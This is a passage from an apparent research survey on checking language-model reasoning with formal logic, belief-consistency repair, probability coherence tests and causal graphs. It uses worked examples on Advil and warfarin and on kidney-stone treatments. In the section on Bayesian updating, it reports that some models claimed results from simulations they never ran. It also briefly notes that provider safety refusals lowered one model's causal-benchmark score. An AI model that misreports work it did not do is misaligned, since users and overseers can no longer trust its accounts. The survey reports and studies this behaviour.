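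The reviewers found one error involving an exception that appeared far from the rule it modified. The policy first says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. It later allows refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denied them boarding. The model had translated both statements as rules without exceptions, so they conflicted in those cases. The reviewers discovered the conflict when a question about denied boarding produced the verdict "impossible".

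The mistranslated R3 wouldn't cause a conflict like this, so a reviewer would need the right test case to find the error. The correct rule and the "exactly when" version give the same answer when nobody has approved, and differ only when a pharmacist has approved. A solver can generate such cases systematically, but a person must still decide what the answer should be. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

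### Errors in FOLIO and MALLS

The standard test sets for this kind of translation contain many mistranslations. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a larger set of sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4. The formula was wrong in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries.

Some errors were typing mistakes or missing brackets, but most were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. For instance, one sentence in MALLS means that a vacation is relaxing *if* it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula means that every relaxing vacation includes them.

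The FOLIO figure sounds worse than it is, because 73 of its entries are stories of about six sentences, and an entry counts as wrong if any sentence in it is wrong. If each faulty entry has only one bad sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong. Brunello and colleagues also corrected 17 of the 202 labels (8.4%) for whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. That share is larger than the 7.5-point gap between SymbolLKG and Logic-LM on FOLIO, so the gap may not be meaningful.

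Correcting the entries raised the measured accuracy of Gemma 4, an open Google model, from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. Part of the increase may come from the cleaner vocabulary that the model received with the corrected entries. Clearly, though, the original tests marked many good translations as wrong.

Gemma 4 also helped find errors. Brunello and colleagues had it judge each formula and suggest a replacement for any it flagged, then simulated a reviewer who checked the flagged entries first. The simulated reviewer reached 90% accuracy after checking about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. Starting from the original formulas and checking them in random order, the reviewer had to check 76% of either set to reach the same accuracy. The simulation assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake, but the two real auditors initially disagreed about whether a formula was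 correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries.

### Sentences that resist formalization

Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries to be ambiguous, meaning that a competent translator could defend two formulas that aren't equivalent. Several patterns kept recurring:

| Sentence | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Some pets are not mammals | At least one isn't | At least two aren't |
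| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds | A pet could be both | No pet is both |
| An organization is non-profit if it meets three conditions | Others may also be non-profit | Only these are non-profit |
| The cube is red | Some cube is red | There is exactly one cube, and it is red |
| A child has a mother | Every child has one | A particular child has one |

Human readers often use context to fill in what a text leaves unstated. They know that a pet can't be both a monkey and a bird, but a solver can't use that fact unless somebody adds it as a premise.

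Other sentences are clear enough to a reader but can't be expressed directly in the logic. The free-text Advil answer begins "Most people take Advil", and first-order logic can express "all" and "some" but not "most". The translator also has to decide which drugs count as "drugs like Advil". Fan and colleagues list vague quantities and metaphors among the difficulties for their system. An and colleagues add tables of numbers, cross-references, unclear pronouns, and time limits that the text only implies.

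Sometimes no translator could find the right formula because the document is ambiguous. Ryanair's policy says passengers may get a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours. It doesn't say whether this includes passengers who waited and then took the flight, so the reviewers would have to ask the airline.

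## Finding contradictions among a model's own beliefs

The solvers in the previous section mostly compared a model's answers with premises from a text. A solver can also compare the answers with each other. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example of why this might help. A question-answering system answered that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue. It also answered that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. These answers conflict, so even a reader who knows nothing about oxygen can tell that some of them are wrong.

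*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) defines a model's belief as a statement that the model considers true, whether or not it is. In practice, a statement usually counts as a belief if the model answers yes when asked whether it is true.

A large enough collection of beliefs is a knowledge base. Ghosh and colleagues describe GPTKB v1.5, the store of triples from GPT-4.1, as a way to reveal the beliefs of a model whose weights are private. But plain triples can't contradict each other. To find and remove contradictions, a system also needs a confidence for each answer, rules that link the answers, and a solver that searches for the changes that satisfy the rules with the lowest total penalty.

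### Repairing the Advil beliefs

Suppose a model answers four questions about the Advil example separately, with these confidences:

| Belief | Confidence | Cost of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Advil contains ibuprofen | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Ibuprofen is an NSAID | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| An NSAID is unsafe with warfarin | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Advil is safe with warfarin | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The first three beliefs imply that Advil is unsafe with warfarin, so the four can't all be true. The solver has to flip at least one of them from true to false. The cost of flipping a belief with confidence p is its log-odds:

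cost = ln(p / (1 − p))

This formula treats the confidences as independent probabilities. The probability of any combination is then the product of p for each belief the solver keeps and 1 − p for each one it flips. Each flip multiplies that product by (1 − p)/p, which subtracts the flip's penalty, log(p/(1 − p)), from the product's logarithm. The consistent combination with the lowest total penalty is therefore the most probable.

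Here the solver flips the last belief at a cost of 0.41, and the store correctly lists Advil as unsafe with warfarin.

Suppose the model's confidence is only 0.55 that ibuprofen is an NSAID, but 0.90 that Advil is safe with warfarin. The penalties for flipping these two beliefs become 0.20 and 2.20, so the solver flips the first, which is true. The store now contains these beliefs: Advil contains ibuprofen, ibuprofen is not an NSAID, NSAIDs are unsafe with warfarin, and Advil is safe with warfarin. They are consistent, but the dangerous answer is still there, and the repair has removed the contradiction that might have led someone to investigate.

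A person would have to confirm two beliefs to fix this. If they only cite the FDA label and mark "ibuprofen is an NSAID" as certain, the flip with the lowest penalty, 1.73, becomes "an NSAID is unsafe with warfarin", and Advil is still marked safe. The solver flips the right belief only after the person confirms the one about warfarin too.

If the confidences are independent and the beliefs must be consistent, the solver's choice has a 52% chance of being entirely right in the first case and 54% in the second. A repaired store that keeps only "true" and "false" doesn't show how close these decisions were, so it should also keep the original confidences and a log of which beliefs the solver flipped.

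### Three early systems

BeliefBank tested this approach on true-or-false questions about 85 animals and plants. A model called Macaw answered the questions, and Kassner's team supplied 2,612 rules from existing databases, for example that a dog has a tail and that nothing is both a dog and a bird. After each 10% of the questions, the solver revised all the answers so far. In some runs, the system also reminded Macaw of its earlier answers. For example, Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but gave the right answer when reminded that swallows are not fish.

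Writing rules by hand is slow, so Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, estimated them with a second model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their system, ConCoRD, uses log-odds as the penalty for flipping a belief. The penalty for breaking a relation that the second model gives probability q is −ln(1 − q). In one illustration, the first model's most likely answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The second model detects a contradiction between the two answers, and the solver changes Afghanistan's to Kabul.

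*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the language model supplies the rules too. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the model writes statements that would together imply that option. The system then asks the model whether it believes each statement and each inference, and repeats the process for the new statements. This is backward chaining, as in MYCIN, except that the model writes the rules as it goes. REFLEX also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The resulting graphs averaged more than 350 nodes per question.

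In the results table, consistency is how often the system believes a rule's conclusion when it believes the rule's conditions. Accuracy is the F1 score for the first two systems and roughly the percentage of correct answers for REFLEX.

| System and questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, without reminders | 72.5 | 96.0 | 69.3 | 85.8 |
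| BeliefBank, with reminders | 72.5 | 97.0 | 69.3 | 86.6 |
| ConCoRD, smaller Macaw model | 83.5 | 92.0 | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

All three systems made the answers much more consistent, but REFLEX barely changed accuracy. BeliefBank's large accuracy gain has several likely causes besides consistency. Macaw answered yes far too often, even to "a poodle is a bathroom", and only about 54% of its yes answers were right. Rules about what can't be true together are good at removing false yes answers, and these rules added knowledge from outside the model. Kassner and colleagues used the same rules to derive many of the reference answers, so a store that follows the rules will tend to match those answers.

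ConCoRD had no hand-written rules, yet it also improved accuracy on nearly the same questions. It beat a version that used BeliefBank's rules, which reached an F1 of 86.2. The second model may have contributed its own knowledge, for instance that if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet. REFLEX had no such outside help, which probably explains why its answers became more consistent but not more accurate.

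The errors support this explanation. Among 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, Kassner and colleagues traced about 30% to a missing rule and about 30% to false beliefs that the solver failed to correct. In one case, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas always provide fresh water. But it also strongly believed that a delta is a reservoir and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver flipped the correct belief, as in the second Advil case. Some rules were also bad. For example, from "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement", the model concluded that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

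BeliefBank made similar mistakes with hand-written rules. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. However, the store also held that rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linked those traits to being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed a strong rule against that conclusion, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

BeliefBank and REFLEX derive the penalty for flipping a belief from the model's confidence in it rather than from the log-odds of that confidence. This choice can change which beliefs the solver flips. Suppose a belief held at 0.99 conflicts with two held at 0.60. With unscaled confidences, flipping the nearly certain belief carries a lower penalty (0.99) than flipping the two doubtful ones (1.20), so the solver flips the nearly certain one. With log-odds, the penalties are 4.60 and 0.81, so it flips the doubtful ones.

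All three teams tuned their weights on questions with known answers. Mitchell's team, for example, tuned the weight given to the original answers relative to the estimated relations, and the best value varied by task. So even these systems needed some ground truth to decide which beliefs to change.

In REFLEX, the repaired graph determines the answer, which is an advantage for a checker. The printed reasons therefore pass the faithfulness check for the system as a whole, though Kassner's team make no claim about how the language model arrived at its beliefs. The reasons fail the source check because the model is the only source for each belief.

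### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Any three of the four Advil beliefs can be true together, but all four can't. ConCoRD would miss this conflict because it compares only two statements at a time. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) points out that most current fact-checking methods have the same limitation. It also describes chains of claims in which changing any one claim switches the set between consistent and inconsistent, so a judge has to consider every claim.

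QXR uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims is consistent. If it isn't, the system splits the group and checks each half. If neither half conflicts on its own, it holds one half fixed while narrowing down the other. It continues until it has a group in which removing any one claim would resolve the conflict. If the model's judgments are always correct, finding a conflict among k claims in a set of n takes on the order of k log n checks. The system then deletes a small number of claims so that every conflicting group loses at least one.

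He and colleagues report that QXR kept substantially more valid claims than asking a model to judge the whole set at once. But QXR is designed to delete as few claims as possible, regardless of confidence, so deleting any one of the four Advil beliefs would count as an equally good repair. Deletion has one advantage over flipping. It could remove the fact that ibuprofen is an NSAID from the store, but it wouldn't add the false claim that it isn't.

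*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a solver instead of a language model to check whether answers contradict each other. The system translates each new answer into logic and adds it to the earlier ones. If the answers conflict, the solver returns a smaller set that can't all be true. A person can then investigate that set instead of accepting an automatic repair. However, a bad translation could produce a false alarm or hide a real conflict.

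Finding the smallest repair can take impractically long for a large set of beliefs. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) looks for cycles in a model's answers about relations, such as Ann is older than Bob, Bob is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ann. Its inconsistency score is based on the smallest number of answers that must be removed to break every cycle. The researchers can calculate only an upper bound on that number, so a model may be more consistent than its score suggests.

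*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* aims to correct the model itself by making it unlearn beliefs. This could fix the cause of an error, but it requires changing the model's weights, which has the side effects described in earlier sections.

### Testing probabilities against each other

A system that stores only "true" and "false" can't detect that a model's probabilities disagree. Before testing those probabilities, it helps to check whether they measure anything stable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model for 16 different responses about the same unknown, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tried to predict some of the responses from the others, using a single number as the model's degree of belief. One set of cases was about whether to test patients for kidney disease.

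For highly capable models, the predictions ordered responses correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also found that a stated probability was a fairly good measure of the underlying number. So a strong model's confidences are probably reasonable inputs for a consistency test, though this doesn't show that they are correct.

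The law of total probability provides such a test:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), summed over every possible state z

Here X is the event, z is a possible state of something unknown, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z holds. The states must cover every possibility without overlapping.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied this test to seven current models. One of his items asks whether a textile plant will close, given conflicting reports from three news sources and a record of how often each was right before. The *Vigoum Gazette* may be a careful or a careless source. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that it is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.374 that the plant will close if it isn't. Therefore

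P(close) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate chat, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He then compared its direct answer for P(X) with the answer computed from its other probabilities. If a model gave the correct values for the parts but answered 0.35 directly, the gap would be

ln(0.35/0.65) − ln(0.307/0.693) ≈ 0.20 log-odds.

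Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

All the models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Because Potash generated the items from known numbers, he could also measure how far each direct answer was from the truth. The table gives gaps and errors in log-odds. A small gap is at most 0.1 and a large one is above 0.5.

| Model | Mean gap | Correlation of gap with error | Mean error, small gap | Mean error, large gap | Computed answer closer to truth, large gap |
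|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | too few cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | too few cases |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 28% |

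The two most consistent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Models did best on simple calculations with every number given. They did worst when the evidence was in words such as "usually" and the answer depended on several linked claims.

Some gaps arose only because answers changed with the wording of the question. Potash asked part of the set in three wordings to separate these from inconsistencies that persisted across wordings. Gemini and GLM had the same mean gap, but GLM's came mostly from wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much more of Gemini's gap persisted. The persistent gaps also varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them.

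The models passed simpler tests in almost every case. Their probabilities for the possible states added up to about 1, and they did well on a causal version of the law, the back-door formula, which the next section explains.

### A large gap means an error somewhere

For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. This must be true to some extent, because the gap between two answers can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth:

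gap ≤ error of direct answer + error of computed answer

If the gap is 0.5, at least one of the answers is off by 0.25 or more. A user can therefore tell that something is wrong without knowing the right answer, so the test is useful when nobody can look the answer up yet.

The correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 probably overstate how useful the gap is as a warning, because they combine easy and hard items. Direct answers had an average error of 0.09 when the item gave all the numbers and 0.69 when it used only verbal descriptions, and the gaps were also larger on the verbal items. A user could get part of the same warning by noticing that the evidence is vague. Correlations within each type of item would better measure what the gap adds.

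The gap also doesn't indicate which answer to trust. When it was large, the computed answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Claude Haiku, so a rule such as "trust the computed answer" would help with Gemini and do harm with Claude Haiku. Potash could discover this only because he had the correct answers.

A small gap doesn't prove the answers are accurate, since both can be wrong in the same direction. Even when the gap was small, the direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Part of that error comes from how a model translates a word like "usually" into a number, because the "true" value for such a word is somewhat arbitrary.

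Potash's motivation was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would combine many such probabilities (discussed in a later section). His results suggest that the choice of model would matter a great deal for such a system, but they come from only 95 items per model. They also cover only unknowns with a few possible states, while real questions may have causes that nobody has thought to list.

### Updating beliefs on new evidence

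A model that keeps beliefs over time must also revise them correctly. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models can do this.

The first step was to check whether the probabilities were consistent enough to update, by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a model that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets that together pay out exactly $1. When the model gave its probabilities in separate chats, nearly every combination of model and rule allowed such bets in more than half of the scenarios. When it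 gave them all in one chat, such bets were possible in only 3 of 30 scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Gemma 4.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no shared record across chats. That is plausible, but a model that can see its earlier answers may also fit its later answers to them, even if the earlier ones were wrong. Asking in separate chats, as Potash did, is therefore a better way to find hidden errors.

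The team tested updating with two tasks. In one, the model played Twenty Questions, and they compared its beliefs about the hidden animal with what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own probabilities for each answer. This tests only consistency, so a model that wrongly thinks penguins can fly could still pass. In the other task, ProteinWorld, the model has to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments. The prompt contains all the necessary probabilities, so there is a correct answer to compare with.

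Without written reasoning, all five open models updated their beliefs badly on both tasks. By the end, the probability they gave the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. The three models that supported reasoning improved greatly when it was switched on. Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game and matched the ideal reasoner on the simple version of ProteinWorld.

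Some reasoning seems to make answers much more consistent, but there is little evidence that more of it helps further. Filbry's team compared reasoning with none, whereas all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent. Potash found that longer reasoning didn't make answers more consistent. His two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used almost 17,000.

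In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no exact formula gives the answer, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Models recognized this without a hint, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could write and run Python code, it ran a real simulation and came close to the ideal answer. The code also makes the work easier to check, because others can read and rerun it.

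Filbry and colleagues suggest that capable models no longer need tight external control over each update. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of current beliefs, so that separate chats stay consistent and people can inspect intermediate results. But such a record can also preserve early mistakes. In the BeliefBank experiments, reminding the model Macaw of its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal made it change its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. When a person corrected about six bad beliefs after the first tenth of the questions, the corrections raised final accuracy and consistency by 2 points each, not counting their direct effect.

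## Checking what-if claims with a causal model

A model's probabilities can agree with each other and still mislead someone making a decision. The share of patients who recovered after a treatment may differ from the share who would recover if everybody received it. Probability tests like those in the previous section don't detect when a model confuses the two. A causal model makes the difference explicit and shows which assumptions an answer depends on.

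### Which kidney-stone treatment works better?

A standard example uses the records of 700 patients who received one of two treatments:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B succeeded more often overall, but A succeeded more often for small stones and for large ones. This happened because large stones are harder to treat, and doctors gave A to 77% of the patients with large stones but only 24% of those with small ones. Even if a knowledge base stored every number in this table with a perfect source, a hospital could not use those numbers alone to decide which treatment to choose.

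That takes a structural causal model, which gives each variable an equation. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, write the general form as Vᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ), where Paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes and Uᵢ for every other influence on it. For the kidney stones, the equations could be:

- size = f₁(U₁)
- treatment = f₂(size, U₂)
- recovery = f₃(treatment, size, U₃)

The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect: size → treatment, size → recovery, and treatment → recovery.

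An intervention, written do(treatment = A), replaces the second equation with the constant A. This deletes the arrow from size to treatment, because stone size no longer influences which treatment the patient gets. The other equations stay the same.

The hospital wants to know the recovery rate under do(A) and do(B), but the records come from doctors who took size into account. The back-door formula calculates the first from the second:

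P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) P(y | x, z), summed over every value z

Here x is the treatment, y is recovery and z is the stone's size. The formula works if z isn't an effect of the treatment and blocks every "back-door" path, meaning a path between treatment and recovery that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The only such path here is treatment ← size → recovery. Each size group must also include patients who received each treatment.

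Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones. So:

- P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 83.3%
- P(recovery | do(B)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 77.9%

If the graph is right, the hospital should choose A.

A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened, such as whether A would have worked for a patient with a large stone for whom B failed. To answer it, we keep that patient's U values and change only the treatment. The table doesn't determine the answer. The chance that A would have worked is 14% if A works for everyone B would have helped plus a few more, and 100% if A works for everyone for whom B fails. Both possibilities fit the table and predict the same recovery rates under do(A) and do(B). A confident claim about what would have happened to one patient therefore needs more support than a claim about which treatment is better on average.

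### What a missing arrow claims

A missing arrow in a causal graph is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another, whereas a missing entry in a store of triples under the open-world assumption means only that the answer is unknown. Leaving a common cause of two variables out of the graph is also a claim, namely that no such cause exists.

The kidney-stone graph has no arrow from treatment to size, so it assumes that the treatment didn't change the recorded size. It also has no fourth variable that affects both treatment and recovery. A doctor could object that frail patients may have received one treatment more often and also recovered less often.

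Data can test some missing arrows. Suppose a graph contains rain → wet roads → accidents, with no arrow from rain straight to accidents. Then among days with equally wet roads, accidents should be no more common when it is raining. If they are, the graph is wrong, perhaps because rain also makes it harder to see. The kidney-stone graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so the table can't contradict it in this way.

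Now suppose that a nurse recorded the stone's size a week after treatment began, and that B works partly by shrinking stones. The arrow would then run from treatment to size. Adjusting for size would compare only patients whose stones ended up in the same size group, which would hide part of B's benefit. This graph has no back-door path, so we should compare the overall success rates, which are 83% for B and 78% for A. The recommendation therefore changes from A to B, even though the numbers in the table are the same.

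Rule R1 in the Advil example, that taking an NSAID with an anticoagulant raises the risk of bleeding, has the same issue because its evidence comes largely from patient records. Doctors may avoid giving NSAIDs to patients who have had ulcers, and those patients are also more likely to bleed. If so, the records would understate the danger. The checker could learn that it needs to adjust for past ulcers from a graph that included them, but not from the rule alone.

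### How language models do on causal questions

The best-known test is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how they made its 10,000 questions. A program picks a causal graph and a query, works out the correct answer with a causal inference engine, and translates everything into English. The yes-or-no questions cover associations, interventions and counterfactuals. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, each question supplies the graph and the numbers, so CLadder doesn't test whether a model can find the right graph.

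Scores have risen quickly. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), GPT-4 with chain of thought correctly answered 70.4% of questions overall and 62.1% of the counterfactual ones. The early reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored about 92% on a sample of 100 questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 new questions and found that current reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

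Researchers disagree about whether such scores show causal reasoning. In 2023, Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements from their training text without reasoning about causes. For example, a model can answer that smoking causes cancer because the claim appears in thousands of documents.

One reply is that memorized facts can't explain the CLadder scores, which hardly changed when Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns in their questions with nonsense words. Another is that causal knowledge can be useful even if a model is only repeating it. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) argue in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* that it gives the model a sensible first guess about which experiments to run. That is a good reason to use a model as a source of hypotheses, but it concedes the argument's main point, that the model is repeating causal knowledge.

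Clarke and colleagues found that the shortcuts in CLadder come from how the program builds its questions, so changing the nouns doesn't remove them. This seriously weakens the first reply. A program being tested can answer many questions about average effects by comparing just the first two probabilities in the text, even when the text gives seven. The same shortcut would work on the kidney stones if a question listed the small stones first. The program could answer that A is better because 93% is more than 87%, without using the large stones or the graph.

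To measure how well such shortcuts work, the team trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It reached 87% accuracy. They also trained four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder. Before this training, the models scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000.

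A formal calculation needs the text that describes the background and the graph, but deleting it lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models with high CLadder scores also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with a similar design.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data. They can't confirm this for closed models, whose training data is secret. The result of the deletion test has another possible explanation. A question that gives recovery rates for each combination of treatment and stone size reveals much of the graph, so a capable model might reconstruct what the researchers removed. It is harder to find another explanation for the failure on CounterBench. At the least, a high CLadder score is weak evidence that a model will reason correctly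 about a new causal problem.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a dataset of more than 200,000 items that tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, then A and B must both cause C, assuming there are no hidden causes and no effects that exactly cancel out. If A and B are also correlated with each other, the correlations are usually not enough to determine the direction of causation.

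Several language models did poorly on this test. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) improved the results of five models by asking them one question for each step of the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding causal graphs. This also makes the work easier to check, because a reader can see which step went wrong. But an ordinary program can run the same algorithm without making reasoning mistakes.

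### Writing the graph and leaving the calculation to code

A language model that answers a causal question in text may mention that stone sizes differed, but the reader still has to work out which graph it assumed and whether it calculated correctly. If the model instead writes only the three arrows and the question, a program finds the back-door path through size, adjusts for size, and calculates 83.3% and 77.9%.

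In the second design, the reader can concentrate on checking the arrows. If the model had written treatment → size, the program would have returned 78% and 83%, and the reader could trace the wrong recommendation to that arrow. The calculation from the graph onwards passes the faithfulness check because changing the arrow changes the answer.

Arithmetic is probably no longer the main weakness of strong models, since the models that Potash tested did well on the back-door formula. Choosing the graph and recognizing when no graph-based calculation can give an answer matter more.

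*CausalDS* tests whether a model can work out a causal graph from a story, then write and run code to estimate an effect from a table of data. If the effect can't be calculated from the kind of data available, the model should decline to estimate it. In one story, a subsidy and the soil's permeability determine whether farmers irrigate, and permeability also affects erosion. Nobody has measured permeability, so no adjustment can block the back-door path it creates between irrigation and erosion, however many farms are in the table.

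The table shows some results from a 100-task exam, run three times on each model. Numerical errors are relative to a scale set for each type of task.

| Model | Right-or-wrong tasks passed (%) | Passed in all three runs (%) | Median numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 94.1 | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 76.5 | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 70.6 | 0.223 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 67.6 | 0.140 |
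| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 64.7 | 0.080 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 61.8 | 0.103 |

GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on the right-or-wrong tasks, which include decisions to decline. GLM 5.3 estimated numbers as accurately as GPT-6 Astra but was much less reliable on those tasks. So a model can be good at calculating an effect and still fail to decline questions that have no answer. But only about 34 tasks were right-or-wrong, and safety refusals by the provider affected Claude Fable 5.1's score.

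These results are better evidence than CLadder scores, because the model must find the graph and the problems are newly generated. But the *CausalDS* program checks every story against the true graph, so a careful reader can recover that graph from the text, which may not be possible with a hospital's records.

### Where the arrows come from

Cooper and Velasquez give the basic reason observational data often can't determine a causal graph. If A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. With more variables, groups of graphs imply the same correlations, and more observational data can't distinguish them.

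For the kidney stones, six graphs connect all three variables without a loop, and all six fit the table equally well. Treatment comes before recovery, which rules out three of them. Of the remaining three, the one in which stone size affects treatment implies that A is better, while the two in which treatment affects stone size imply that B is better. We can choose between them only with information from outside the table, such as when somebody measured the stones.

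A randomized trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments by chance, which removes every arrow into the treatment. Cooper and Velasquez cite a result that n − 1 interventions are enough, and sometimes necessary, to work out a graph of n variables. Extra assumptions, such as those about the shape of the random variation, can also determine some arrows without an experiment, but then a checker has to examine those assumptions too.

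Experts usually draw the causal graph, because the experiments needed to infer it are often expensive or unethical. ACE, which uses a small language model to choose experiments, takes the graph as given and learns only the equations. A language model could propose the arrows instead, but it would then be their only source, as GPT-4.1 was for the triples in GPTKB.

Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, tested this approach. Their system answers questions about whether a change in X makes Y more or less likely, as follows:

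1. A language model lists up to three direct effects of X and says whether X increases or decreases each one. It then does the same for the most promising effects, up to four links from X.
2. A program collects the chains that lead from X to Y.
3. The same language model judges each link by considering what would happen to the effect if someone changed the cause. The program multiplies the scores along each chain and drops chains below 0.6.
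4. The program works out the direction of each remaining chain (two decreases make an increase) and adds up the evidence for "more" and "less". If the evidence is weak or mixed, the language model can make the final decision after reading the chains.

The method beat the best alternative prompt by between 1 and 28.5 points in all nine comparisons, which covered three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three question sets. But Lan and colleagues report the best of several attempts, which can inflate scores when there are only two possible answers.

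The medical questions have a more basic problem. Lan and colleagues labelled them by comparing how common a disease is among patients with and without a symptom, which is an association. Their main example asks whether a patient noticing no new fatigue or muscle aches makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. The official answer, "less", is sensible as a diagnosis. But fatigue is a symptom of the disease, so relieving it wouldn't change whether the patient is infected. The correct answer to the causal question is "no effect", which wasn't an option.

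The system answered "less", which matched the label, after two bad chains outvoted a third. In one chain, having no symptoms worsens a patient's overall health, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely. In another, a higher probability of infection makes the disease *less* likely. These links are absurd, yet the ones the system kept scored roughly 0.9 to 1.0.

This is a good argument for writing the chains down, because a doctor could reject them at a glance. But the model that proposed the links also audited them and gave them high scores, which made a bad argument look well tested. Lan and colleagues warn that the system does not perform formal causal identification and that its medical outputs should not be treated as definitive.

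### Causal graphs for agents that act

A language model that takes actions, such as changing a customer's order, needs to predict their results. A representation used for this is called a world model, and some proposals for safe AI, covered in the next section, depend on one. The simplest kind of world model is a sequence model, which learns from past records which events usually follow others.

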